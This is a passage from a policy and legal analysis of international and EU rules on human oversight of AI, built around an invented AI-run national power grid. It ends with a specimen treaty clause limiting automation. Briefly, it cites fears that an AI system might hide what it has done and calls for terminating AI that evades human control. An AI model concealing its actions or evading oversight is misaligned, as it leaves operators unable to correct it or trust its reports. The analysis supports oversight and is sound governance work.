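The G7 presented the Code as provisional, calling on organisations to follow the listed actions while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 also promised to review the Code and to propose ways to monitor whether organisations followed it. The promise of monitoring led to the reporting scheme.

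### The reporting scheme and its first results

In 2024, at the G7's request, the OECD drafted a questionnaire about the Code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The reporting scheme opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer in their own words. The OECD publishes the answers online and invites yearly updates.

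The first questionnaire's seven sections covered identifying risks, managing risks and information security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and wider social benefits. Organisations had to explain, for example, how they decided that a system was fit to leave development, and whether they trained staff in risk management. No question mentioned human oversight or critical infrastructure, though organisations could raise either subject when they described their risks and safeguards.

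*A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the 19 organisations whose reports the OECD published in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several Japanese technology companies, small consultancies and a preparatory school. None was an electricity company, but the scheme already included some operators of critical infrastructure, since KDDI, NTT, SoftBank and TELUS run telecommunications networks. CAIDP counted 25 reporting organisations by May 2026.

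The reports from two leading developers contain little about oversight of a system in use. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to the company's website, and its answer about the steps taken to address risks across the AI lifecycle consists only of such a reference. The report is more specific about staff training, stating that "all staff are educated on the Responsible Scaling Policy during onboarding". That policy links the company's safeguards to how capable its models are. The report does not describe how a customer should supervise a model that controls equipment.

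OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) opens by describing a similar system. OpenAI scores its models by capability and by the risk that remains after mitigation, and "Models with a “High” capability score require safeguards". In both cases, the company oversees its own models through internal policies. Such oversight can reduce the risk that a dangerous model reaches a grid operator, but it does not give the operator's engineers control over the model once it is running.

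*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed 20 reports for the OECD in September 2025. Ten of its main findings appear in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Many organisations had dedicated teams, committees and board oversight. All of this is institutional oversight, and none of the ten findings concerns people supervising a system while it operates.

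When the OECD (2025) announced the analysis, it said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. But the evidence was what the developers had chosen to report about themselves. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire was unstructured. He also found that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If they are right, a binding law may explain some of the good practice they reported under a voluntary code.

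### Version 2.0 and what the reports can show

The OECD launched a second version of the scheme in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It described the change as extending the scheme beyond large model developers. The new version has separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications with them and companies that deploy AI. It also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A grid company could now report as a deployer, even though the Code still addresses developers.

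More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch. They included RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, and telecommunications companies such as KDDI and TELUS. The list did not include any power grid operators, or Anthropic and Google, which had both reported in 2025. Organisations can submit reports at any time, but only those that arrived by 1 September 2026 will be used in the next analysis, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

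RATP's report could be a useful precedent. If a transport company explains who can stop its AI systems, how quickly and with what training, a regulator could ask a grid company for the same information. Yearly reports could also reveal important steps towards automation, such as a shift from "an engineer approves every change" to "an engineer monitors changes". If an accident showed that nobody could disconnect the system, an earlier report claiming otherwise would be evidence against the company.

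The scheme cannot establish whether a report is true. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations it lists. A published report therefore does not show that an independent engineer has tested the override or checked night-shift staffing. A company with poor safeguards can also decline to take part or omit relevant details.

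The reports are also difficult to compare. According to the OECD, participants strongly object to any ranking because it could penalise honesty and deter others from joining. This concern is reasonable, since a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that concealed it. But without a common standard, readers cannot easily tell whether one operator's oversight is better than another's. More specific questions, such as how long an operator's grid could run without AI, would help because they are harder to answer with a general commitment to safety.

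The new version might come closer to including such questions, because the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the scheme as aligned with the Due Diligence Guidance, which mentions how people oversee a system's output. Even so, the scheme could only be used to ask operators whether they keep people in charge, not to require it.

### G7 statements since 2025

In recent statements, the G7 has used the Code mainly to build trust in AI so that more organisations will adopt it. At their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, on 17 June 2025, the leaders issued the statement *AI for Prosperity* and launched an AI Adoption Roadmap. They planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to foster trust", as CAIDP quotes it. In December 2025, their technology ministers praised the reporting scheme for contributing to users' trust and asked the OECD to make the reports easier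 to understand.

Two weeks before the summit, CAIDP had urged the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. It wanted human oversight of every AI system that affects people's rights, and ratification of the Council of Europe's Convention. It also called for a "termination obligation" for AI systems that evade human control. This obligation would go well beyond the OECD's clause, under which it should merely be possible to decommission a system. A government that applied the obligation to power grids would also have to require operators to be able to run the network without the AI.

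Support for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process extends beyond the G7. Its Friends Group, which Japan launched in 2024, had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, when it adopted an action plan. Membership is voluntary and signals support for the process, so it does not show that these governments would accept a rule on who must be in a control room.

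## What the texts would require of a power grid run by AI

The following case is invented. A private company runs a country's high-voltage electricity network under a government licence. It buys an AI system to balance supply and demand, switch power lines in and out of service, choose which districts lose power in a shortage and restart the network after a blackout. Protective relays, which contain no AI, still disconnect faulty lines by themselves. The company is considering three ways of staffing its control room:

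- **Version A:** the full shift of engineers stays and approves each action before the AI carries it out.
- **Version B:** one supervisor remains, working from another site, with a button that stops the AI.
- **Version C:** nobody watches.

In this example, the country belongs to the Council of Europe, the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, but not to the EU. It has ratified the Council of Europe's Convention, which is in force in the example but was not in late October 2026. The table covers the same five questions for each text. The answers hold for all three versions, because staffing affects only whether the company follows a text. The last row shows what would change if the company were in the EU.

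| Text | Does it address the company or its state? | Does the case fall within its scope? | What does it call for? | Is that a duty? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Convention | The state | Yes, but the main chapters may not cover a private company, and the state could invoke national security | Oversight suited to the risk; risk management | Yes, for the state | A national oversight body; other Parties can only review and discuss |
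| Explanatory Report to the Convention | The state | As for the Convention | Trained overseers with authority; constraints the AI cannot override | No | Nobody |
| UN resolution 78/265 | Mainly states | Yes, but the oversight clause fits only rationing well | Promotion of human oversight; no AI that poses undue risks to human rights | No | Nobody |
| Global Digital Compact | Governments jointly | Yes | Effective human oversight | No | Nobody |
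| UNESCO Recommendation | Mainly states | Yes, and its strictest wording covers rationing | A final human decision on matters of life and death | No | Nobody |
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, the company and the developer | Yes | Safeguards such as a capacity for human oversight; a safe way to override the AI | No | Nobody; a committee reviews progress |
| G7 Code | The developer | Only if the AI is among the most advanced | Tests for dangers to critical infrastructure | No | Nobody; developers may publish reports |
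| EU AI Act | The company and the developer | Probably, if the state has designated the company as critical | A system that people can oversee; competent people to oversee it | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | National authorities, which can impose fines |

### How the three versions compare under the international texts

Version A would comply with every text in the table if the engineers really assess what they approve, but no text requires Version A. UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to requiring it, but the company could follow the Recommendation by leaving only rationing and perhaps some emergency shutdowns to engineers.

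Version B is harder to judge. Its single supervisor could count as human oversight under the UN resolution and as a "capacity" for oversight under the OECD Principles. The supervisor would also fit the Explanatory Report if trained and free to press the stop button. The button alone would not meet the OECD's call for a safe override, because something else would have to run the network once the AI stopped. During rationing, version B would depart from UNESCO's wording, because a supervisor who can only stop the AI does not choose which districts lose power.

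Version C would plainly contradict the Global Digital Compact's principle of effective human oversight, but the company would break no law by ignoring that principle. Version C could even be compatible with the G7 Code, and with the OECD Principles if a second AI system could disconnect the first.

The Convention is the only international text in the table that creates a duty. It might allow version C, because a state could try to comply with Article 8 through a regulator's audits. Against this, one could argue that audits are not adequate oversight of a system that could black out a country in minutes, because the auditors would arrive too late. That is a reasonable reading of "adequate", but no international court could impose it under the Convention. In a case under the European Convention on Human Rights after a fatal blackout, the court would examine the state's precautions, not the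 company's staffing.

### The human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes a binding duty of human oversight that extends to infrastructure. The EU has promised to apply the Convention to private companies through the Act. In its 2025 proposal to join the Convention, the European Commission wrote that the Act should be the exclusive means of implementing the treaty in the EU, alongside other relevant EU law.

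The Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Under Annex III, point 2, these include systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The reason given in Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is that a failure could endanger life and health "at large scale" and disrupt social and economic activity (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

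Article 14 deals with design, which is mainly the developer's responsibility. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", so a yearly audit would not be enough. Oversight must also match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify them for the operator to carry out, or do both. As appropriate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to monitor it, override its outputs and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

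The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator, here the grid company, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at work, but the article gives them no veto.

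A recital to the Act, again reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, repeats the Convention commentary's recommendations on built-in constraints and qualified overseers almost word for word. In the EU, Article 26 also includes the requirements for overseers, so those requirements bind operators. The built-in constraints are only in the recital, which can help a court interpret the Act but does not create a separate duty.

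National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, would enforce these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, but left critical infrastructure to national authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*.

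### When a grid's AI counts as a safety component

The company would have these duties only if its AI was a "safety component". In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a narrow reading of this term in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. To qualify, an AI system would have to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that could injure people or damage property. It could do so by detecting dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform staff, support their work or improve efficiency would not qualify. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

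The Commission's electricity examples show how narrow the high-risk category is. It includes a system that detects anomalies in a grid's data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns. It doesn't include a system that forecasts demand, or one that warns the control room of an impending outage so that an operator can switch loads. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances at intervals such as 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction in such a system could affect the grid's stability and supply, but finds no direct link between the system and potential harm.

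None of the electricity examples is an AI system that runs the network. The closest example is from road traffic. The European Commission treats a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but excludes one that analyses traffic without directly triggering changes. By analogy, an AI system that switches power lines on and off should be high-risk. The company could still raise three objections.

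One could argue that a blackout need not damage the network, since a city can lose its electricity while every line and transformer remains intact. If a safety component must protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, an AI system that only keeps the supply going might not count as one. The Commission reasons similarly about a traffic analysis system, which it says may affect the availability of services but does not inherently trigger harm.

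The company could also cite Recital 55, which describes safety components as systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can operate without one, but an AI system that runs the whole grid does not, because the grid would depend on it. Taken literally, the recital would therefore exempt the company's AI. The Commission's examples are inconsistent. It classifies an AI system that detects heavy loads on bridges as high-risk, although it notes that bridges can be managed without it. Yet it excludes the traffic analysis system partly because traffic systems can function without it.

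The company's third argument could be that its protective relays, and not the AI, are the safety components, because relays can save a transformer from burning out. The Commission advises taking account of any backup that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. But relays do not control how scarce electricity is shared out or how a network is restarted, and they can cut off customers when they isolate a fault.

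The Digital Omnibus, adopted after the draft guidelines, weakens all three arguments. Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The European Union also amended Article 6 to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation and similar matters. However, under the amended article, any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is still a safety component. A national blackout would endanger health whether or not it damaged equipment, and a recital cannot override an article. The better reading is therefore that an AI system in charge of a national grid is a safety component. The company could still argue that the word "component" excludes a system that controls the whole network, so the Commission should settle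 this in its final guidelines. In September 2026, the list of examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* still referred readers to the draft.

Under the draft guidelines, the company's government must also have identified it as a critical entity under a separate EU law on resilience. A national grid operator would probably qualify, but a small local network might not. McCann FitzGerald point out that the same AI system would then be high-risk at one company and not at another. A company can keep its status confidential and still use the purchase contract to require its supplier to comply with the high-risk rules. The draft excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, though it may cover the electrical parts of a nuclear power station.

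Keeping people involved would not by itself take the AI out of the high-risk category. The European Commission states that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that developers cannot lower a system's classification just by requiring human involvement. The developer also could not avoid the rules by splitting the system into modules that together did the same job. However, the Commission partly excludes one anomaly detector because a human operator checks its results. The developer might use the same reasoning to claim that the AI in version A only gives advice, but the claim would be weak if the same system also carried out the switching.

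If the AI fell outside the definition, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to it. The EU would then have to show that other laws, such as its rules on electricity supply, provided the oversight that Article 8 of the Convention requires. It could do so, but those laws would not necessarily require anyone to supervise the AI.

### The postponed dates and the systems already in use

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved their start date for critical infrastructure and other uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not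 ready.

One duty concerning staff already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Developers and operators previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The company could comply by offering its supervisor a suitable course, at least until the stricter requirements on competence and training begin in December 2027.

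The delay matters most to a company that acts quickly. Under Article 111, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market or in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. If the company installed its AI in November 2027, it could run version C for years without breaching Article 26. The European Union explains in a recital that the exemption applies to a type and model, not only to individual units. A developer that had lawfully sold one unit before the deadline could therefore sell identical ones to other grid companies in 2029.

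This exemption may be narrower than it looks, because developers often update AI systems. Replacing the underlying model with a more capable one would probably be a significant change, but correcting a minor fault probably would not. A company that wanted to keep its exemption would have a reason to refuse major updates, including some that made the system safer. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline might apply to a grid run directly by a government department, but would not obviously apply to one run by a licensed private company.

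### Whether the Act would allow each version

If the AI is high-risk and the company installs it after 2 December 2027, version C would be unlawful. Article 26 requires the company to assign oversight to people, and in version C it has assigned nobody. A second AI system could not fill the role, because the Act refers to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings.

The company might try to avoid this result by naming an engineer who was on call and read a report each morning. The Act does not explicitly require someone to watch a high-risk system at every moment, and occasional checks might be enough for a slow-moving system. But because oversight must match the risk and the AI's autonomy, such checks would be hard to defend for a national grid, where an error can spread in seconds. An authority would have a strong case against the company, but it would have to argue from these general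 standards.

Version B would probably be lawful if the supervisor was competent, trained, well supported and free to intervene. The Act does not require supervisors to work on site, and it mentions a stop button like the one in version B. However, the system must come to a halt "in a safe state", so the company would need a way to keep the network stable after the supervisor pressed the button, and the developer would have to design for this. Whether version B satisfies Article 14 could also depend on whether one person can supervise a national grid effectively, which is a question about human performance.

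The duty to suspend a dangerous system is also a problem for version B. If the company had dismissed most of its engineers and had no other means of running the network, it could obey only by cutting off the country's electricity. The European Commission's text of Article 26 does not expressly require keeping enough staff to operate without the AI. A regulator could reasonably infer that the company needs a workable fallback, but this could be conventional software.

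Version A would also be lawful, but the Act does not require it. The European Commission explains that classifying a use as high-risk does not prohibit it and is meant to promote trust in AI and its adoption in sensitive areas. The Act therefore requires oversight without limiting automation. The company may automate every task in the control room, including choosing which districts lose power, as long as people can supervise the system effectively and somebody is assigned to do so.

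The Act also sets no staffing level for the grid. Article 26 leaves the operator free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the developer has specified. In Article 14(5), the EU's legislators normally require at least two people to verify a match from a system that identifies individuals by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it. They set no such minimum for infrastructure, so a regulator that wanted two engineers on every shift would have to show that one was not enough in the particular case.

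The developer could choose to set a number instead. If its instructions specified three qualified engineers for each shift, the company would have to provide them, because Article 26 requires operators to use the system as instructed. Competition for sales would discourage developers from asking for many staff, but an authority could challenge instructions that provided too little oversight for the risk.

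A national government might also want to require by law a minimum number of engineers in every grid control room. Article 26 leaves operators' other duties under national law intact, which would help such a rule if it applied whether or not the grid used AI. A rule aimed specifically at AI would be more vulnerable, because the European Commission describes the Act as fully harmonising the rules on the sale and use of AI systems, and a company could argue that a member state had no power to add its own conditions. The government would therefore be safer writing the requirement into its electricity law.

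## How well human overseers perform, and what a binding limit would need to specify

Version B of the grid case leaves one remote supervisor in charge of an AI system that runs a national network. This arrangement protects people only if the supervisor notices when the AI goes wrong and acts in time. Experiments suggest that people often fail at this, though how often depends on who they are and how they work. Little of the evidence comes from power grids, because AI is new to their control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one of the first tools in use, GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and lets them choose.

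### Accepting wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment on automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

Wrong AI predictions can greatly impair human judgment when the stakes are high. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance worsened by more than 100% on the researchers' measure, even though the screen also showed data that did not support the prediction.

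Most of these participants were students, and experienced staff may do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. Many participants in those six studies were online workers who had no stake in the answer and good reason to hurry.

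Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. But people who enter a military academy may differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from training.

Grid engineers are trained experts doing their own job, which counts in their favour. But researchers have to include many AI errors to study them, whereas a good grid AI might go years without a serious one. By then, its supervisor would have thousands of hours' experience of the system being right.

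### Losing track of an automated plant

The recent experiment closest to a grid control room used a simulated chemical plant. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had 48 volunteers, mostly students, deal with three equipment failures. An AI system diagnosed the fault and recommended actions for 25 of them, while 23 worked without it. In the first failure, the group with AI took the initial corrective step in about 40% of the time the other group needed. In the third, the difference was not significant.

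The researchers also interrupted the volunteers to ask what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The group with AI scored lower, but in questionnaires afterwards the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. This suggests that an operator may lose track of a plant without realising it. The AI's help could still be worth this loss of awareness as long as the AI is right, but the experiment tested failures of equipment, not failures of the AI.

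Aviation provides evidence about leaving one person alone with automation. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly a long-haul airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while a single pilot was in charge, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. In another, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

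A sleeping colleague is not an immediate backup either. Rutten and colleagues cite earlier research in which grogginess lasted up to 35 minutes after waking, although their own experiment found no effect on performance. They concluded that no one can currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. Their experiments had few participants, and the manufacturers had not given them details of the planned safety systems, so their conclusion does not establish that the practice is dangerous. EASA decided that it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operation of large airliners, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

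A simulator session is too short to show whether operators lose their skills over months or years. The usual argument that they do dates back to Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which Green (2021) cites in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Automation can make the tasks left to people harder while their skills deteriorate. On a grid, for example, an engineer who had not restarted a network for ten years would have to do it in the worst conditions, with the AI switched off.

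### Pressure from deadlines and employers

Amoroso argues that time limits, deference to superiors and punishment for mistakes discourage people from overriding AI, and cites an experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024). In it, 302 paid online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. For some reviews, the workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. On those reviews, they took about 20 seconds instead of their usual 30, became worse at telling good advice from bad, and were slightly less accurate overall.

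On other reviews, where the workers lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed. Haduong and Smith's results therefore support Amoroso's point about time but not the one about punishment. Their study did not test deference to a superior.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in a setting closer to an ordinary workplace, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed the AI just as often whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests before fairness.

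Engineers might catch more errors than these professionals did, since an overloaded power line shows up on an instrument, whereas discrimination is hard to detect in a single decision. The finding about company interests is more worrying for a grid, because an engineer who suspects a fault may hesitate to disconnect an AI system if a false alarm would cost the employer millions.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

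Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the algorithm decides. Others require that officials be free to disagree with the algorithm, but in most of the studies Green cites, people override good advice and accept bad advice. The strictest documents call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

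Green's larger objection is that such rules can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use and, when it fails, directing the blame at the person supervising it. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined, but the people who had chosen the system were not held responsible.

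A lone grid supervisor could easily end up in the same position. After a blackout, the company could point out that the supervisor had a stop button and did not press it, even if nobody could have understood the problem in time.

Green argues for institutional oversight of government algorithms, not for letting them run unsupervised. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate. EASA similarly asks for proof of equal safety before allowing an airline to do without a second pilot.

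Green's critique is weaker when applied to engineers running a grid than to officials checking thousands of individual decisions. Green mainly discusses courts, police and welfare agencies, and acknowledges one evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Engineers who missed an error could still disconnect the AI and run the grid themselves, provided they had kept the skills to do so.

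### Amoroso's conditions for effective oversight

Amoroso accepts that a person's presence alone is not enough and sets four conditions for useful oversight. Operators need control while the system is running. They also need the competence, training and authority that the Convention's Explanatory Report recommends, and their training should cover how the system tends to fail and how someone might manipulate it. The interface should help them intervene rather than nudge them into agreeing. Finally, their organisation should reward scrutiny and make it safe to object, a condition the Explanatory Report does not mention.

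The evidence supports some of this advice more than the rest. Amoroso wants systems to explain their recommendations, but in the Ohio State University experiment such information had little influence once participants saw the AI's prediction. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* notes that detailed explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. Asking operators to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's can reduce overreliance. A grid company could do this when planning the next day's rationing, but not when operators have only seconds to respond to a fault.

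Training reduces automation bias but, according to Green, does not eliminate it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. However, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) points out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between developers and operators. Awareness does little to help an overseer who is tired, alone or afraid of being blamed, so staffing and working conditions matter at least as much.

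### What an automation limit would have to state

Existing international texts mostly call for "oversight" or "human oversight" and leave the details to governments or companies. A binding limit would need to specify five of those details.

A binding limit would have to name the functions it reserves for people. Green would leave people the decisions that require weighing conflicting aims, and allow automation where a reliable algorithm only has to make a prediction. On a power grid, this suggests that people should decide how to ration electricity, but that the second-by-second balancing of supply and demand could be automated. The case for reserving the restart of a network after a blackout is less obvious, but operators usually have time to think, and doing it themselves would keep a vital skill in use. Protective relays would need an explicit exemption.

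The number of people also matters, because a person working alone has nobody to check their work or take over while they rest. In aviation, EU regulations already require two pilots on commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, apart from some turboprops. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, has argued before the UN's civil aviation organisation that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. The federation has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but Rutten and colleagues independently reached a compatible conclusion. For a grid, keeping two posts filled around the clock would take more than eight full-time staff. A rule for grids should count the people on duty in each control room, since a company could otherwise share two engineers among several networks.

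Existing texts cover authority best, at least in the Convention's commentary, and contain less about information. If an AI system might hide what it has done, as the UN's scientific panel fears, engineers need measurements that do not pass through it. They also need protection from punishment if they disconnect the system in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

To remain able to run the network without AI, a company must retain enough engineers and conventional equipment, and must practise manual operation. This will probably become harder. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, explain that renewable energy is bringing more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins. A single test at installation would not be enough, because a company that could manage without AI then might be unable to five years later.

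Verification is the hardest element. An inspector can count engineers from a staff rota and check that they are awake with a device like the one that tests whether a train driver is responsive, but neither check shows that the engineers understand what is happening. Counting how often they override the AI would be misleading, because engineers should rarely override a system that is nearly always right. Researchers at Ohio State University recommend testing people and AI together when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. An inspector could put a shift of engineers in a simulator, give them false advice and observe how they respond. During the test, the inspector should also ask them about the state of the network, because the volunteers in the chemical plant experiment did not notice their own loss of awareness.

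### A specimen clause for an electricity grid

The following clause is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it, and its numbers are invented.

> 1. Each Party shall ensure that, on every electricity transmission network in its territory, a qualified engineer decides which areas lose supply during a shortage and in what order supply returns after a blackout. An automated system may present options, but shall not carry one out until the engineer has chosen it.
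> 2. At least two qualified engineers shall be on duty in each control room at all times. They shall not supervise any other network during the same shift.
> 3. Each engineer on duty may reverse an automated system's actions or disconnect the system without seeking permission. The network operator shall provide measurements that do not pass through the system, and shall not penalise an engineer who intervenes in good faith.
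> 4. The network operator shall employ enough qualified engineers to run the network for 14 days without artificial intelligence. Twice a year, on dates that an independent inspector chooses, it shall run the network this way for eight hours.
> 5. The inspector shall test the engineers and the automated system together at least once a year, without notice, and shall include false advice in the test. An operator that fails a test under paragraph 4 or 5 shall not automate any further task until it passes.
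> 6. Paragraph 1 does not apply to automatic devices that must act within one minute to prevent damage or a wider blackout, if a qualified engineer has approved their settings.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 limit automation, and the rest make those limits useful. The penalty in paragraph 5 is mild because ordering a company that failed the test to switch off its AI could cause a blackout. But a company that has already automated everything else would have little to lose by failing.

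A company could also comply with paragraph 1 in name only. Its AI might present one sensible plan beside two absurd ones, making the engineer's choice a formality. Requiring engineers to draft their own plan first would help, but it would take longer. A company could also misuse the one-minute exemption by responding slowly to a growing shortage and letting automatic devices make the cuts, so the inspector would have to investigate every use of the exemption.

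The definitions leave further gaps. Governments could define "qualified" differently, with one requiring ten years' experience and another only a weekend course. "Transmission network" covers high-voltage lines but not the local networks that deliver electricity to homes, so an AI system could still choose which streets to disconnect. A company might also pay customers for the right to switch off their heating remotely, and argue that an AI system using that right was managing demand rather than cutting supply.

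## Extending the Council of Europe Convention to critical infrastructure

Governments that wanted to make a rule like the specimen clause binding could build on the Council of Europe's Convention. They could recommend a stricter reading, publish guidance, amend the Convention, or add a protocol, which is a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Only a protocol is likely to produce a binding limit on automation. Some earlier Council of Europe protocols entered into force within about three years of opening for signature, but others took much longer.

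### Recommendations by the Conference of the Parties

Once the Convention is in force, representatives of its Parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. Article 23 allows the Conference to recommend how Parties should interpret and apply the Convention. For example, it could recommend that "adequate" oversight under Article 8 should include having a qualified person who can disconnect any AI system that controls a national grid.

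Such a recommendation would not be binding. The Council of Europe's commentary describes these recommendations as a joint opinion that Parties should take into account in good faith. A government could consider the recommendation and reject it for stated reasons without breaching any obligation. If every Party supported it, however, it might carry more weight in court, because under the Vienna Convention interpreters must take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning.

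The Conference could clarify how much oversight is adequate, but it could not plausibly read "oversight" to mean that a person must do the task. It therefore could not use Article 8 to reserve rationing decisions for engineers. A Party that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies could also argue that Article 8 does not apply to its privately owned grid.

The treaty sets no timetable for the Conference's meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. With only five Parties, three could force a meeting. According to the commentary, the Conference can meet only at such a request, but the treaty's wording is broader and takes precedence.

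The Parties must agree on rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the Convention's entry into force. The treaty does not specify how they will vote on recommendations. If the Parties require consensus, any one of them could block a recommendation on power grids. If they require only a simple majority and the EU gets the 27 votes it wants, the EU could outvote all the other early Parties.

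### Guidance from the AI committee

The Council of Europe can issue guidance without waiting for ratifications. In January 2026, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over from the committee that negotiated the Convention. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET is the Convention's custodian until the Conference of the Parties exists.

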